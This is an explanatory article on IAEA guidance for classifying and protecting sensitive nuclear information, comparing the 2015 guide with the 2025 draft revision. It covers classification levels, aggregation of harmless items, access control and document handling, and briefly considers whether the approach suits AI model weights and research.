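# IAEA guidance on classifying and protecting sensitive nuclear information, and how far it applies to AI research and model weights

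## What is the IAEA's guidance on nuclear information?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation whose main aim is to widen the peaceful use of atomic energy. Since 2006 it has published a series of documents on nuclear security, which means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving radioactive substances. *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), number 23-G in the series, gives states non-binding advice on which nuclear information needs protection, how to grade it, who may see it and how to guard the papers and computers that hold it. Its replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), is a draft at the last step before publication and will not bind states either.

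The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series* has four tiers. The Fundamentals, at the top, set out what a state's security arrangements should achieve. The Recommendations list the measures that states should take to achieve it. Implementing Guides explain how a state could carry out those measures, and Technical Guidance gives detail on particular methods and techniques. A G in a document's number marks an Implementing Guide, such as the 2015 guide, and a T marks Technical Guidance.

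Outside experts help IAEA staff write each text. For the upper three tiers, the staff also hold open meetings and then give every member state 120 days to comment. The resulting consensus document is worded generally, often uses "should", and leaves each government to settle the details in its own law.

### From a treaty clause to a guide

The duty to protect information begins with the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that states adopted in 1979 and agreed to extend in July 2005. The extension covers nuclear facilities and peaceful nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport. According to the IAEA, it entered into force in May 2016. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) counts 136 parties.

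The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* contains twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L. Under Principle L, a single sentence headed "Confidentiality", the state should set requirements for protecting the confidentiality of information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities. Unlike the IAEA's guidance, the treaty binds its parties, but they must apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Principle L also leaves open which information qualifies and how strictly to guard it. Under a separate, firmer article, a government that receives information in confidence from another party may pass it to others only with that party's consent.

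Principle L covers only the disclosure of information relevant to physical protection, such as fences, locks and guards. The IAEA widened the idea in 2013 in *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, the top-tier Fundamentals and number 20 in the series. A state's "regime" is all of its laws, authorities and measures for nuclear security. The Fundamentals also cover other radioactive material, including sources used in hospitals and industry, and call for national rules to protect sensitive information and the equipment that handles it.

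The IAEA's guidance is based on its definition of sensitive information, which is information in any form, including software, whose unauthorised disclosure, modification, alteration, destruction or denial of use could compromise nuclear security. The definition therefore covers corrupting a file as well as reading it without permission.

The 2015 guide explains how to put these short statements into practice. It came out a year before the amendment took effect and Principle L first became legally binding.

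### What it means to protect information

Information security, as the IAEA uses the term, preserves three properties.

- **Confidentiality** means that unauthorised people, organisations and processes do not get the information. A thief who obtains a nuclear site's security plan learns where the barriers stand, whether the guards carry weapons and how long the response force needs to arrive.
- **Integrity** means that the information is accurate and complete. Plants use calibration tables to convert raw sensor values into usable readings. Someone who alters such a table can upset several safety functions at once without stealing anything.
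- **Availability** means that authorised people and systems can reach and use the information when they need it. If an attacker suppresses a high-radiation signal, the safety system that should react to it may leave a containment valve open.

StJohn-Green and a co-author give the last example in *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a conference paper on the revision of the guide.

Measures that protect one property of information can weaken another. For example, restricting access to a procedure too tightly may keep it confidential but prevent an operator from using it in an emergency. In the 2025 draft, the IAEA therefore advises organisations to prioritise integrity and availability over confidentiality wherever their loss would do more harm to safety or security.

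The IAEA also distinguishes information from the equipment that handles it. An information object is a collection of information that someone can label and that gives a reader enough context to judge its importance, such as a printed security plan or a program file. An information asset is equipment that stores, processes, controls or transmits information, from a mechanical safe to a computer network. When the equipment is computer-based and handles sensitive information, the IAEA calls it a sensitive digital asset.

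These distinctions matter because most security measures can be applied only to objects, equipment and people. A spoken remark, for example, cannot be marked "Secret". The IAEA can offer little beyond training to prevent leaks through conversation, and it warns that a listener who gathers enough fragments may work out the missing context without help.

### Where computer security fits

Computer security is the part of information security that protects computer-based systems against compromise. A plan printed on paper and kept in a safe needs information security but not computer security, while the same plan on a server needs both.

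The IAEA's 2015 guide covers sensitive information in every form. *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (42-G), an Implementing Guide from 2021, applies the same ideas to computer systems across a state's nuclear sector. *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (17-T, Rev. 1) is Technical Guidance for individual sites and covers topics such as sorting a plant's systems into graded security levels.

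The more general guide is the oldest of the three, and its age is one reason for the revision. IAEA staff reviewed it in 2021 and found its terms inconsistent with the newer computer guidance. Their plan for a new version, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), also cites the spread of digital technology in nuclear work and attackers' changing methods. It explains why the 2021 computer guide had emphasized integrity and availability so heavily. Computers can gather and send huge quantities of information, which makes any single compromise worse. They also take physical actions based on data without human involvement, and an attacker who falsifies that data can lead a machine or its operator to take the wrong action.

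StJohn-Green and a co-author go further and argue that the 2015 guide treats information like nuclear material, which is considered secure as long as it is marked and stays in a safe. But a thief can copy a document and leave the original in place, or reconstruct its contents from other sources. StJohn-Green concludes that the old framework dealt almost exclusively with containing physical objects.

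In 2015 the IAEA already listed intangible knowledge among the things to secure, told organisations to attend to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and asked them to consider accumulations of information. But its 2015 guide still puts more weight on confidentiality, because it classifies information by the consequences of unauthorised *disclosure*, and the class determines how strictly the holder must guard it. This works badly for information such as a sensor table that would be harmless to read but disastrous to alter.

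### Where the revision stands

The revision, working number NST070, has moved roughly on schedule. Member states had until 2 December 2024 to comment on the draft, then titled *Information Security for Nuclear Security*, according to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note*. In 2025 the committee of member states that oversees the series took up a new title and a revised scope, meant to clarify which responsibilities are national and which are international. The *Chair's report* (2025), a summary from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), records that the text then went out for silent approval, which means it passes unless a member objects.

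The resulting draft is dated 24 September 2025 and is at Step 12 of the IAEA's process. At this step, a deputy director general decides whether the text needs more consultation, a publications committee considers it and editors review it. Only publication remains after that, because Implementing Guides do not need approval from the IAEA's board. The IAEA's 2022 plan set a target of 2026. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation that tracks IAEA drafts, still listed the text at Step 12 on its 2026 page for *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security*.

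Until the new version appears, the 2015 guide remains the IAEA's published advice. The 2025 draft better reflects current thinking, although editors may still change its wording. The IAEA is also revising the higher-level documents, the Fundamentals and the three main sets of Recommendations, according to its list of *Nuclear security guidance under development*, but those revisions are at a much earlier stage.

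### Who carries the duties

A **competent authority** is the government body that a state designates to set and enforce the rules. The amended Convention requires such a body for physical protection in general, and under Principle D, it should be effectively independent of any agency that promotes nuclear energy. For sensitive information, the IAEA suggests in the 2025 draft that states consider naming one or more authorities to oversee and enforce information security law. National security services usually write a country's general secrecy rules. These may contain nothing specific to reactors or radioactive sources, and the competent authority's task is to fill that gap.

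A **regulated entity** is an organisation that has access to sensitive information and falls under the rules. The operator of a power station is the obvious example, but the state decides which organisations count and may include government bodies and suppliers of goods and services. Some firms affect security without having access to sensitive information. The IAEA's examples are a company that sells document safes and a cloud provider that runs encrypted computations without seeing the data. If such firms are not regulated entities, the state can impose requirements on them directly or have their customers do so by contract.

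The **design basis threat** is the state's description of the adversaries that protection must withstand. The IAEA has a separate guide to it, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, with a step-by-step method that covers both physical and computer attacks. Every operator uses the same description, so a site does not have to guess whether to prepare for a lone intruder or a trained team. The description is also sensitive information, because it would show a reader what kind of attack the defences were not designed to stop.

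### What the guidance leaves out

The 2015 guide and the 2025 draft cover sensitive information about civil uses of nuclear and other radioactive material, and about related facilities and activities. They do not cover the design of nuclear bombs. Both concentrate on material under regulatory control, though states can also apply the general advice to lost or smuggled material. Information that a state classifies for other purposes, such as defence, follows that state's other rules.

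The IAEA's 2025 draft adds an exclusion for information that is valuable to a company's operations or finances but not sensitive for nuclear security or its interface with safety. A fuel supplier's price list would be an example. The 2015 guide does not state this exclusion, but its definition of sensitive information leads to much the same result because it is also based on harm to nuclear security.

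Information with commercial value can still fall within the scope of the guidance. A vendor's drawing of a control system may be a trade secret and also reveal a weakness that a saboteur could use. The drawing then needs protection because of the weakness, regardless of its commercial value. The IAEA adds that the holder may misjudge how sensitive information is. For example, an operator may see the detailed configuration of a safety system as routine, while an attacker would find it very useful. The IAEA advises protecting information according to the most serious consequence that anyone could cause with it.

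### Why the question of AI arises

Some people concerned with the security of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether the same practices could protect three kinds of information that AI developers keep private. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a trained AI model. A training recipe is the methods, settings and data choices a developer uses to train a model. Unpublished AI research is what a developer's staff have learned about building or improving AI systems but have not released, from finished papers to notes on failed experiments.

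The IAEA did not write its guidance for AI research or model weights. Participants in the debate over its revision discuss AI mainly as a tool that defenders may adopt and as a danger to nuclear secrets. StJohn-Green, for example, warns that language models can piece together sensitive facts about a plant from scattered public data. Using nuclear practice to protect AI developers' own secrets would mean applying its method to a different subject.

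The IAEA's guidance is attractive as a model for AI because AI companies and civil nuclear operators face similar risks. Anyone who copies a model's weights file gets a working model without paying to train it. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. A training recipe is even smaller than the weights, and a few employees may know much of it from memory. If a model could help its user attack computer networks or build weapons, its theft would harm the public as well as the company. Many civil nuclear operators are also companies that hold information others could use to cause widespread harm. The IAEA has already published advice, agreed among states, on how to grade such information and who should supervise its holders.

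The IAEA's guidance does not accept commercial reasons for secrecy, which makes its method harder to apply to AI. Model weights and training recipes are among an AI developer's most valuable property, and much of the reason for keeping them secret is competition. To use the nuclear method, a developer or government would have to show, item by item, how the public could be harmed if someone stole, altered or blocked access to the information.

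## Which nuclear information is sensitive, and how is it classified?

Protecting information takes money and staff time, so the IAEA does not expect nuclear organisations to guard all of theirs equally. Each state has to decide which information is sensitive and how strictly its holders should guard it. In the 2025 draft, both decisions depend on what people and machines do with the information.

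### From a raw signal to a running plant

The draft's model is a chain that starts with abstract information, such as facts, ideas, instructions and thoughts. Examples include a sensor's stream of binary numbers and a handwritten note of the highest number of guards on duty that doesn't explain what the number means.

Someone then adds context, which turns the information into an information object. The stream of numbers becomes a temperature log for a particular pipe, and the guard figure becomes part of a roster. The contents of an object have something in common, such as a purpose or a risk, so one label can cover them all.

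People and information assets act on these objects. An operator compares the temperature with the limit in a written procedure, or a controller does the same automatically. Their actions affect a function, which is a set of activities with a specific objective, such as keeping the nuclear reaction under control or detecting intruders at the fence. This work also produces new information, which people and information assets then act on.

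An attacker usually wants to disrupt the function at the end of the chain, and can do so through any earlier link by falsifying the signal, editing the procedure, disabling the screen or deceiving the operator.

Defenders can label a document, lock a cabinet, encrypt a disk or vet an employee, but they can't do any of this to a fact itself, so they have fewer places to intervene. The IAEA's first statement of this limit mentioned only objects and assets. Finland's regulator pointed out that security measures also apply to individuals, according to the IAEA's *Information Security for Nuclear Security (NST070)* (2024), a table of comments on the draft with the agency's replies. Sweden's regulator asked the IAEA to limit the statement to "conventional" measures, because others may define security measures more broadly.

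Reviewers questioned the limits of these categories. A Ukrainian reviewer objected that a safe protects information but does not handle it, so it should not count as an information asset. The IAEA kept safes in, partly because member states had already agreed to that in the 2021 computer guide. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, raised the case of a protection system whose visible layout reveals information. Under the draft, a state can classify equipment if an observer could learn sensitive information by looking at it.

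Tying sensitivity to functions also helps to separate public harm from an operator's private loss. An early version of the draft gave sensor values used to control reactivity, which governs the pace of the chain reaction, as an example of sensitive information. French officials replied that if someone disrupts this control while separate safety sensors still work, the reactor only goes out of use, which is a problem for the operator but perhaps not for the state. The IAEA narrowed the example to values on which the safety function depends.

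### Whose view of value counts

The IAEA lists nine kinds of party that may value the same information differently, including governments, regulators, operators, suppliers, the media, the public and potential adversaries. For example, information that an operator uses to run a plant could help an attacker defeat the plant's protection.

StJohn-Green and co-author Mitchell Hewes give the example of an operator who finds a flaw in a piece of equipment, fixes it and files the details as history. If other sites still use the same equipment without the fix, an attacker could use the file to plan an attack on them. The IAEA's list of sensitive information includes a similar case inside a single plant, where a weakness in a minor system indicates that a more important system has the same weakness.

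To estimate an item's value to an adversary, the assessor needs some idea of who the adversary is. The IAEA suggests using the design basis threat or other threat assessments. For example, a diagram of a control network matters more where the state expects skilled hackers. The IAEA acknowledges that assessors may still miss how an item could help an attacker, that they may disagree about its value, and that the right person to judge it can be hard to find. To address these problems, it proposes written guidance for identifying the function an item supports and the harm that would follow if that function failed.

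Almost any fact about a plant could help some attacker, so a state that judged information only by whether it could help an attacker would end up classifying even trivial details. Assessors also need examples of information that they can safely leave open.

### What the IAEA lists as sensitive, and what it leaves open

The IAEA supplies such examples in Annex II of the draft, a table of about 80 entries in 15 areas, including security plans, transport, personnel files, waste and old records. Each entry shows whether the information is typically sensitive, which property needs protection and why. The table does not assign classification levels such as Secret, because each state decides those for itself.

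Seventeen of the entries are "not sensitive". Many of them have a sensitive counterpart on the same subject:

| Subject | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | That a guard force exists | Numbers on each shift, weapons and deployment plans at a site |
| Site layout | A general map of the site's position and limits | Drawings of places where material could be stored |
| Transport containers | General specifications | How well a container resists attack |
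| Response plans | That a plan exists | What the plan contains |
| Security exercises | That an exercise took place | The scenario, the tactics and the results |
| Decommissioning | The plan to close a facility | The construction and security of the building that will treat its waste |

The open items are usually general facts, while the sensitive ones are details about a particular place, time or weakness. The IAEA's main reasons for leaving an item open are that it is already public, such as a map anyone can find online, or that publicising it is useful. For example, knowing that a site has guards and response plans reassures the public and may deter an attacker.

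It is not always clear whether information is sensitive. In 2024, the WNTI proposed an explanation for the entry on transport packages, noting that their designs are typically public but might sometimes help a saboteur. To avoid ambiguity, the IAEA marked the designs "not sensitive" and kept only the statement that they are typically public. This makes the entry easier to use, but it omits the possible risk.

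The IAEA suggests that states consider whether information is already public or an adversary may already have it, since managing a classification level for such information may be impractical. Classifying a plan does not remove the copies already in circulation, although the plan may be as useful to an attacker as before. Old information can also remain sensitive if it is still relevant, as the last entry in the table shows.

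More than two thirds of the sensitive entries list only confidentiality, and the rest involve integrity or availability. The results of a leak investigation need integrity, for example, because an insider could alter them to clear the culprit. The computer code that runs alarms and cameras must stay available because guards rely on it to detect intruders.

Finland's regulator thought this column was a mistake. It argued that someone always needs sensitive information, so availability always matters, and that most decisions also require accurate information. If an honest review put all three properties in every row, the column would add nothing. The IAEA answered that such a table would be impractical and that users of the 2015 guide had valued the annex highly. It kept the column and added a warning that the entries are only examples. A state that copies the table without the warning could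 easily conclude that most nuclear information only needs to be kept secret.

### Choosing a level

Classification starts with an estimate of harm. The IAEA asks the competent authority to consider two ways in which harm can arise. In the first, an adversary reads, alters or blocks the information and so damages an important function directly. In the second, the adversary corrupts or withholds the information to mislead a person or machine into a bad decision. Rosatom asked for this second criterion in 2024. The IAEA also offers a list of tasks with which information might help an attacker:

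- choosing a target
- planning or carrying out a theft or an act of sabotage
- measuring whether an attack would succeed, for example from a study of what would happen if certain equipment failed
- building a crude nuclear or radiological device
- dispersing radioactive material
- attacking the information and computers on which safety and security depend

The authority then rates the harm on a common scale for the whole nuclear sector, so that different sites grade the same consequence the same way. The IAEA's example is a continuous scale that starts at no impact, with stricter protection as the impact rises.

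A continuous scale is hard to use in practice, so the authority divides it into levels. It needs enough levels to be precise, but not so many that the scheme becomes cumbersome. The IAEA's example has three: Secret, Confidential and Restricted. Many states also have a Top Secret level, but civil nuclear organisations almost never use it. The IAEA reserves it for exceptional cases, such as intelligence about a specific and imminent threat. A state that already has a national scheme can use that instead of the IAEA's example.

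Annex I contains a set of tests for each level. An assessor asks what would probably happen if someone compromised the information:

| Kind of harm | Secret | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a nuclear site or transport | Helps an attack that could cause grave damage | Helps an attack that could cause serious damage | Helps an attack that could cause significant damage |
| Foreign relations | International tension or serious damage to relations | Damage to diplomatic relations | Adverse effect on diplomatic relations |
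| People | Direct threat to life, public order, security or liberty | Threat to a person's security or liberty | Substantial distress |
| Security forces and intelligence | Serious damage to their effectiveness | Damage to their effectiveness | Greater difficulty in staying effective |
| Money | Substantial damage to national finances or commerce | Substantial setback to those interests, or a threat to a major organisation's viability | Loss to people or companies, or improper gain |
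| Crime | No separate test | Helps serious crime or hinders its investigation | Helps crime or threatens its investigation |
| Government business | No separate test | Serious obstruction of major policies or disruption of national operations | Obstruction of policy, weaker negotiating position or poorer public management |
| Promises and legal duties | No separate test | No separate test | Breach of a confidence or of a legal limit on disclosure |

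A document presumably needs to meet only one of the tests in a column, because hardly any plant document could raise international tension, endanger lives and damage the national finances all at once.

Only the first row concerns nuclear material, and the other rows could apply to any government department. In the first row, the three levels differ only in the adjective used, which is "grave", "serious" or "significant". The IAEA does not define these words, so the authority has to define them, for example by tying each one to a size of radioactive release. Otherwise, two careful people could classify the same plan at different levels.

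The tests apply only to information that already counts as sensitive. An assessor who read the money row alone could grade a supplier's price list as Restricted, even though it falls outside the guidance.

The authority must also establish who makes these judgements. It can do so in national policy or in the management systems of the organisations that hold the information. The IAEA's 2015 guide describes a workable arrangement in which the authority issues a classification guide listing topics and their sensitivity, and the person who creates a document uses it to choose a level. Recipients may challenge that level but need the originator's permission to change it.

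ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, complained that an early version of the new text did not specify who was in charge of classification. The IAEA accepted the point, and the 2025 draft advises organisations to appoint information owners, who are accountable for protecting particular information.

The last step is to add any caveats, which are extra markings that restrict the handling of a document beyond what its level requires. The IAEA's examples are "no further distribution", "distribution controlled by the originator", "restricted distribution" and "not releasable to foreign nationals". Two Confidential documents can therefore have different rules about whether they may leave the country.

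### Mistakes and unfinished decisions

Too low a classification level exposes information to unacceptable risk, but too high a level costs money and may conflict with a government's promises of openness. The IAEA adds in the 2015 guide that if too many documents carry a high level, the label means less to the people who use it. Excessive secrecy can also be dangerous. The IAEA warns in the 2025 draft that engineers who cannot see crucial design information may build or run a system badly.

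An organisation can usually lower a document's classification level later, but raising it achieves little once many people have seen the document. This favours caution at the start, and the IAEA advises a conservative approach to information that someone has identified as sensitive but not yet classified. The holder should protect it against inappropriate sharing until its classification is decided.

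Sweden's regulator had proposed wider wording that covered any information nobody had yet classified, since some of it might later prove sensitive. The IAEA's version covers only information that has passed a first assessment. An engineer's rough notes on a weakness may therefore not be covered if no one has looked at them, and the IAEA acknowledges elsewhere that information is vulnerable until someone labels and classifies it. The American "born secret" rule avoids this problem for some nuclear information by treating it as classified from the moment it exists.

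### When harmless items add up

Grading each document separately does not account for what an attacker can learn by combining several. The 2025 draft covers three versions of this problem.

Items that are not sensitive individually may become so if the relationship between them gives an adversary useful context. The IAEA advises that organisations may then manage them as sensitive. A large store of sensitive information may also deserve a higher level than any single item in it, because one theft would expose everything. A server holding such a store can therefore need stricter protection than any document on it. A compromise at one organisation may also harm others, as in StJohn-Green's example of the repaired flaw.

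Combining information can also make it safer when figures are added together, because the total can hide details that an attacker needs and could connect if the figures were listed separately. For example, plants keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for". Many states publish a yearly figure for this. The IAEA lists the figures for individual areas of a site as sensitive, but treats the site's annual figure as not sensitive as long as it does not reveal which part of the site the discrepancy came from.

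The IAEA's advice on combinations is sound but hard to follow. Someone has to notice that the items belong together, even though different departments or companies may hold them. An outsider may also have the missing item or infer it from the rest. No organisation can check every combination, but it can look for places where information accumulates, such as shared drives and databases, and for the few facts that would connect otherwise harmless records.

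### Labels for accuracy and access

The labels Secret, Confidential and Restricted traditionally mark information that outsiders should not read. Staff may not realise that "Secret" could also mean "nobody may change this without permission". The IAEA offers three ways to extend the labels to integrity and availability, which a state can combine.

The simplest option is to keep the existing labels and let each one cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Staff have no new labels to learn, but the label no longer shows whether a file is Secret because of the risk of disclosure, alteration or loss.

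A state can instead grade each property separately. The IAEA's example is the label Secret-C, Confidential-I, Restricted-A, where the letters stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The holder can see from the label what to do, but users may find the scheme too complicated.

Software can handle some of that complexity. An information management system could store and enforce the separate grades while showing users a simpler screen, so the person classifying a document would need to understand less of the scheme. But the software cannot make the original judgement of harm or enforce the grades on printed copies.

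Some operators, represented by ENISS, wanted states to regulate only the confidentiality of information and not to grade its integrity or availability. ENISS argued that a leak can harm the nation, whereas wrong or missing technical data affects safety, for which the operator is already responsible. The IAEA replied that a malicious act against the information in a safety system could cause a nuclear event, so protecting that information is part of nuclear security. The IAEA's argument is stronger when someone falsifies data on purpose, because ordinary safety work deals largely with faults and honest errors, while an attacker can choose the false value that does the most damage.

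### An invented power station

Suppose the operator of a power station has to classify five documents. The competent authority has issued a three-level scheme and wants a separate grade for each property.

1. The site security plan describes the barriers, the guards and the response to an attack.
2. A calibration table converts the signals from the reactor's sensors into readings.
3. A catering order requests nine meals for Building 12 at midnight.
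4. A fire-drill notice mentions that the guards use Building 12 for their night breaks.
5. A notice to suppliers asks drivers to avoid the north gate for four nights while contractors repair its barrier.

The security plan is the easiest to grade. A thief who read it could plan sabotage that released radioactive material. The authority counts that as grave damage, so the operator grades the plan's confidentiality Secret. An altered plan could send guards to the wrong place, but they rehearse it often and would probably notice. If the plan were missing during an attack, the response would be slower and less organised. Both dangers are serious rather than grave, so the operator grades integrity and availability Confidential. It also adds the caveat "no further distribution".

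The calibration table is Restricted for confidentiality because reading it would give an attacker modest help. Its integrity grade is Secret, since altering it could feed false readings to several safety functions at once. The operator grades its availability Restricted because staff can quickly restore it from a backup. If the scheme had considered only disclosure, the table would have had a single Restricted label, and the operator could have met the rules by limiting who reads it, with no extra check on who edits it.

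The other three documents are unclassified when the operator assesses them singly. The catering order, for example, shows only that nine people will eat at midnight. But someone who holds all three can estimate how many guards work at night without seeing a roster, and knows when one of the barriers will be out of action. The IAEA lists the number of guards on a shift as sensitive information. The operator grades the set Confidential for disclosure.

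| Document | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Secret | Confidential | Confidential |
| Calibration table | Restricted | Secret | Restricted |
| Catering order | None | None | None |
| Fire-drill notice | None | None | None |
| Gate repair notice | None | None | None |
| The last three together | Confidential | None | None |

Another authority could reasonably choose different levels. Deciding where to label the set is harder. If all three documents are on one shared drive, the operator can restrict access to it, but if the caterer, the safety office and the delivery firms hold them, the operator has no single object to mark. It may be easier to remove a detail that connects the documents, for example by leaving the guards out of the fire-drill notice. The set also becomes less useful after four nights, when the barrier works again, although the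 number of guards stays useful for longer.

### Does the 2015 guide only lock information away?

In their 2026 conference paper, StJohn-Green and Hewes argue that the 2015 guide protects information as if it were an object in a safe. Hewes is the officer responsible for the guide's revision, according to *Information Security for Nuclear Security (NST070)*, an IAEA note inviting comments on it. Hewes therefore has inside knowledge of the subject, but also a reason to emphasise what the new text improves.

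The complaint about labelling objects applies to both IAEA texts. The 2015 text defines information as knowledge in any form but attaches classification labels to objects. The 2025 draft explains the difference between information and objects much better, but it also labels objects, because only objects can carry labels.

StJohn-Green and Hewes add that the old approach offers little guidance on what a disclosure means for a site's security. The 2015 guide does advise investigators to assess the consequences of an incident, including how far the information was compromised and what effects are likely, and then to recommend improvements. But unlike the new draft, it does not connect that assessment to the functions that the plant must keep running.

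StJohn-Green and Hewes's claim about value is weaker. In 2015 the IAEA already said that information may have value to potential adversaries, among others. It also advised assessors to consider whether a compromise at one facility could affect others with similar information assets, which is close to their example of the repaired flaw. The 2025 draft adds an explicit rule that the highest consequence should set the level of protection.

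One paper says the 2015 guide recognised no structural answer to the problem of aggregation. But besides giving advice on accumulations of information, the IAEA said in a 2015 annex that states should consider designating harmless items as sensitive if combining them would reveal something sensitive. The 2025 annex says only that states "could" do so. The real advance in the 2025 draft is that its main advice on designing a classification scheme now covers combinations.

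StJohn-Green and Hewes have better support for their claim that the old guide was written with human readers in mind. The guide's example of altered information misleads authorised users. The 2025 draft adds attacks that mislead machines, and its categories of sensitive information now include whatever a computer system needs to work correctly.

The IAEA's own accounts also suggest that the guide covers more than locking up documents. Its catalogue entry for the guide mentions integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. In 2024, the IAEA defended the new draft's wider scope to ENISS by replying that the old guide already covered all three.

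The critique is right that classifying an item only by the harm from its disclosure is a mistake. This rule would miss the harm from altering the hypothetical calibration table. A state could avoid the problem by reading the old Annex I broadly, since its tests refer to "compromise", which can include alteration. However, the advice that follows those tests covers only how disclosure might help an adversary.

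The 2025 draft now bases classification on the loss of any of the three properties, but it still introduces Secret, Confidential and Restricted as classes that indicate a level of confidentiality. A state that adopted these labels without following the advice on extending them would repeat the weakness that the revision is meant to fix.

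## Who may see sensitive information, and how is it handled from creation to destruction?

A label such as Secret shows staff how strictly to guard a document, but not who may open it. The IAEA's 2025 draft uses two principles to limit access. **Need to know** limits people, processes and systems to the information, capabilities and assets that their authorised work requires. **Least privilege** gives a person or machine only the minimum authority and capabilities needed for a task. For example, a guard commander has to read the plan for responding to an attack but may not need permission to change it.

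In 2015 the IAEA paired "need to know" with a "need to hold" rule. The phrase usually means that permission to read a document does not include permission to keep a copy. It no longer appears in the 2025 draft. This is a small loss, because someone who reads a plan in a supervised room takes away much less information than someone who keeps a copy.

### How people gain and lose access

Under the IAEA's 2015 guide, people may see sensitive information only if they need it for their duties, have the necessary authority, and have passed a trustworthiness check that matches its classification level. A fully vetted manager whose duties don't require the security plan should therefore not see it.

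To apply such conditions, an organisation needs a system for managing permissions. According to the IAEA's 2025 draft, it should settle:

- who is responsible for permissions
- who may read information, who may change it and who may let others in
- how to check and supervise the people who grant access
- how long each permission lasts
- how to withdraw it after an incident, a departure or a change of job
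- how to trace every decision afterwards

The organisation should also confirm each user's identity and keep lists of everyone with access. In 2024 Iran proposed that the system control the extent of access as well as its purpose and timing, because organisations have to limit how much each person can see. The IAEA accepted the wording.

The invented power station from the last section could record access to its security plan like this:

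| Person | Access | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security manager | Read and change the whole plan | Responsible for the plan | On leaving the post |
| Shift commander | Read the response instructions | Leads the guards in an attack | On changing jobs |
| Contractor's engineer | Read the drawings of the north gate | Repairs the barrier | After four nights |
| Auditor | Read the plan and the access records | Checks compliance | At the end of the audit |

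Each entry would also name the person who approved it, and someone other than the security manager would have to check the security manager's own permissions.

The engineer's access expires automatically on a fixed date. The shift commander's access has no end date, so the personnel department has to report any transfer to whoever manages permissions. In 2015 the IAEA also advised organisations to review access rights periodically, which would catch a transfer that nobody reported. The 2025 draft does not repeat that advice.

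When employees leave, the IAEA suggests that the organisation interview them, collect their keys, badges, phones and files, and have them sign a form acknowledging that their duty of confidentiality continues indefinitely. The interview may also reveal a grievance that needs attention. After that, the organisation depends largely on their honesty and fear of prosecution to protect the information they remember.

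### How background checks grow stricter

The state decides how trustworthy a person must be to see information at each level, and what the checks involve. For information with a low classification, the IAEA lets the organisation decide whether to check people at all, and a limited background check may be enough. For higher levels, it advises more comprehensive checks. For example, a clerk who handles only Restricted papers might need no check, while someone who writes a Secret security plan would need a thorough one.

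People given access may also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement with their employer or the competent authority. Messengers and clerks who carry sensitive documents without knowing what is in them need security training too.

The records of these checks need protection from tampering, since anyone who could alter them could get an unsuitable person approved. A person can pass every check and still turn against an employer, so the IAEA also advises organisations to run an insider threat programme, with measures such as requiring two people to authorise critical tasks.

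### Creating the plan

The IAEA's 2015 guide lists eleven processes in the life of sensitive information, including creating, marking, reproducing and destroying it. The 2025 draft groups such activities into four stages: creating, processing, using and disposing. The IAEA notes that no single life cycle is universally accepted and that most have four to seven stages.

StJohn-Green and Hewes distinguish between processing information and using it. Processing covers actions that could affect the information's confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as storing it. Using covers actions that rely on those properties, such as following a plan during an attack. They argue that older life cycles came from records management and dealt more with who had custody of a document than with what people did with it.

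Whoever writes a site security plan gathers scattered facts, such as the strength of a fence and how long a response force takes to arrive, into one document and classifies it, in this case as Secret.

The organisation then has to keep track of the plan. The IAEA suggests a classified document register, which might list each numbered copy, its holder and the date of issue. If the plan is a computer file, the author can put the label in its metadata, the descriptive data attached to it. The file management software should either track the file itself or connect to the register.

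### Storing and sending it

The operator can keep a paper copy in a safe, inside a building with controlled entry, inside a guarded perimeter. Encryption protects a digital copy by making it unreadable without a key. Both methods can also keep out people who need the information, since a guard who cannot find the key during an attack cannot use the plan. Other technical controls fall under computer security.

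Sending the plan takes it outside these layers of protection. The IAEA suggests encrypted channels for files, secure containers for papers in public places and soundproof rooms for briefings. Cuba asked the agency to also cover mobile devices and other storage media. The IAEA marked the comment as accepted, but the final passage on transmission does not mention them. The omission is odd, because the 2015 guide gives the example of a thief who obtains a poorly secured device and uses it to look up details of a nuclear shipment.

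Some information is sensitive only briefly, such as the position of a convoy, and ordinary procedures may be too slow for it. The IAEA allows code words in such cases if other measures are not feasible or proportionate. Users must learn the meanings in advance and keep the context secret, because a listener may quickly guess what the words stand for. StJohn-Green and Hewes welcome this flexibility, which they say the 2015 guide lacks.

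France, which does not allow code words, wanted the passage on code words removed and argued that the IAEA should describe only good practice. The IAEA kept the passage but softened its claim that code words work. It explained that the text gives practical advice to those who use code words and does not advocate using them.

### Copying it and sharing it with contractors

Organisations once limited the spread of a document by controlling photocopiers and counting copies. The IAEA acknowledges that this has become harder. An employee can duplicate a file in seconds, and ordinary backups and email create more copies. The IAEA therefore advises organisations to build protection into the systems on which people create, process and store files.

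Contractors create further copies outside the organisation. Before the operator gives the repair firm its drawings of the north gate, the two should sign a contract that includes a non-disclosure agreement. The operator should make sure the firm has its own information security arrangements, names a contact person and accepts regular inspections of its premises.

In 2015 the IAEA said a contractor's procedures should meet at least the requirements of the organisation that hired it. The 2025 draft calls only for protection that is "broadly equivalent", and allows different measures if necessary. For example, a small firm could lock its drawings in a single cabinet even if the power station that hired it has a staffed document office. The new wording is more realistic, but it leaves the operator to judge whether the contractor's measures are good enough.

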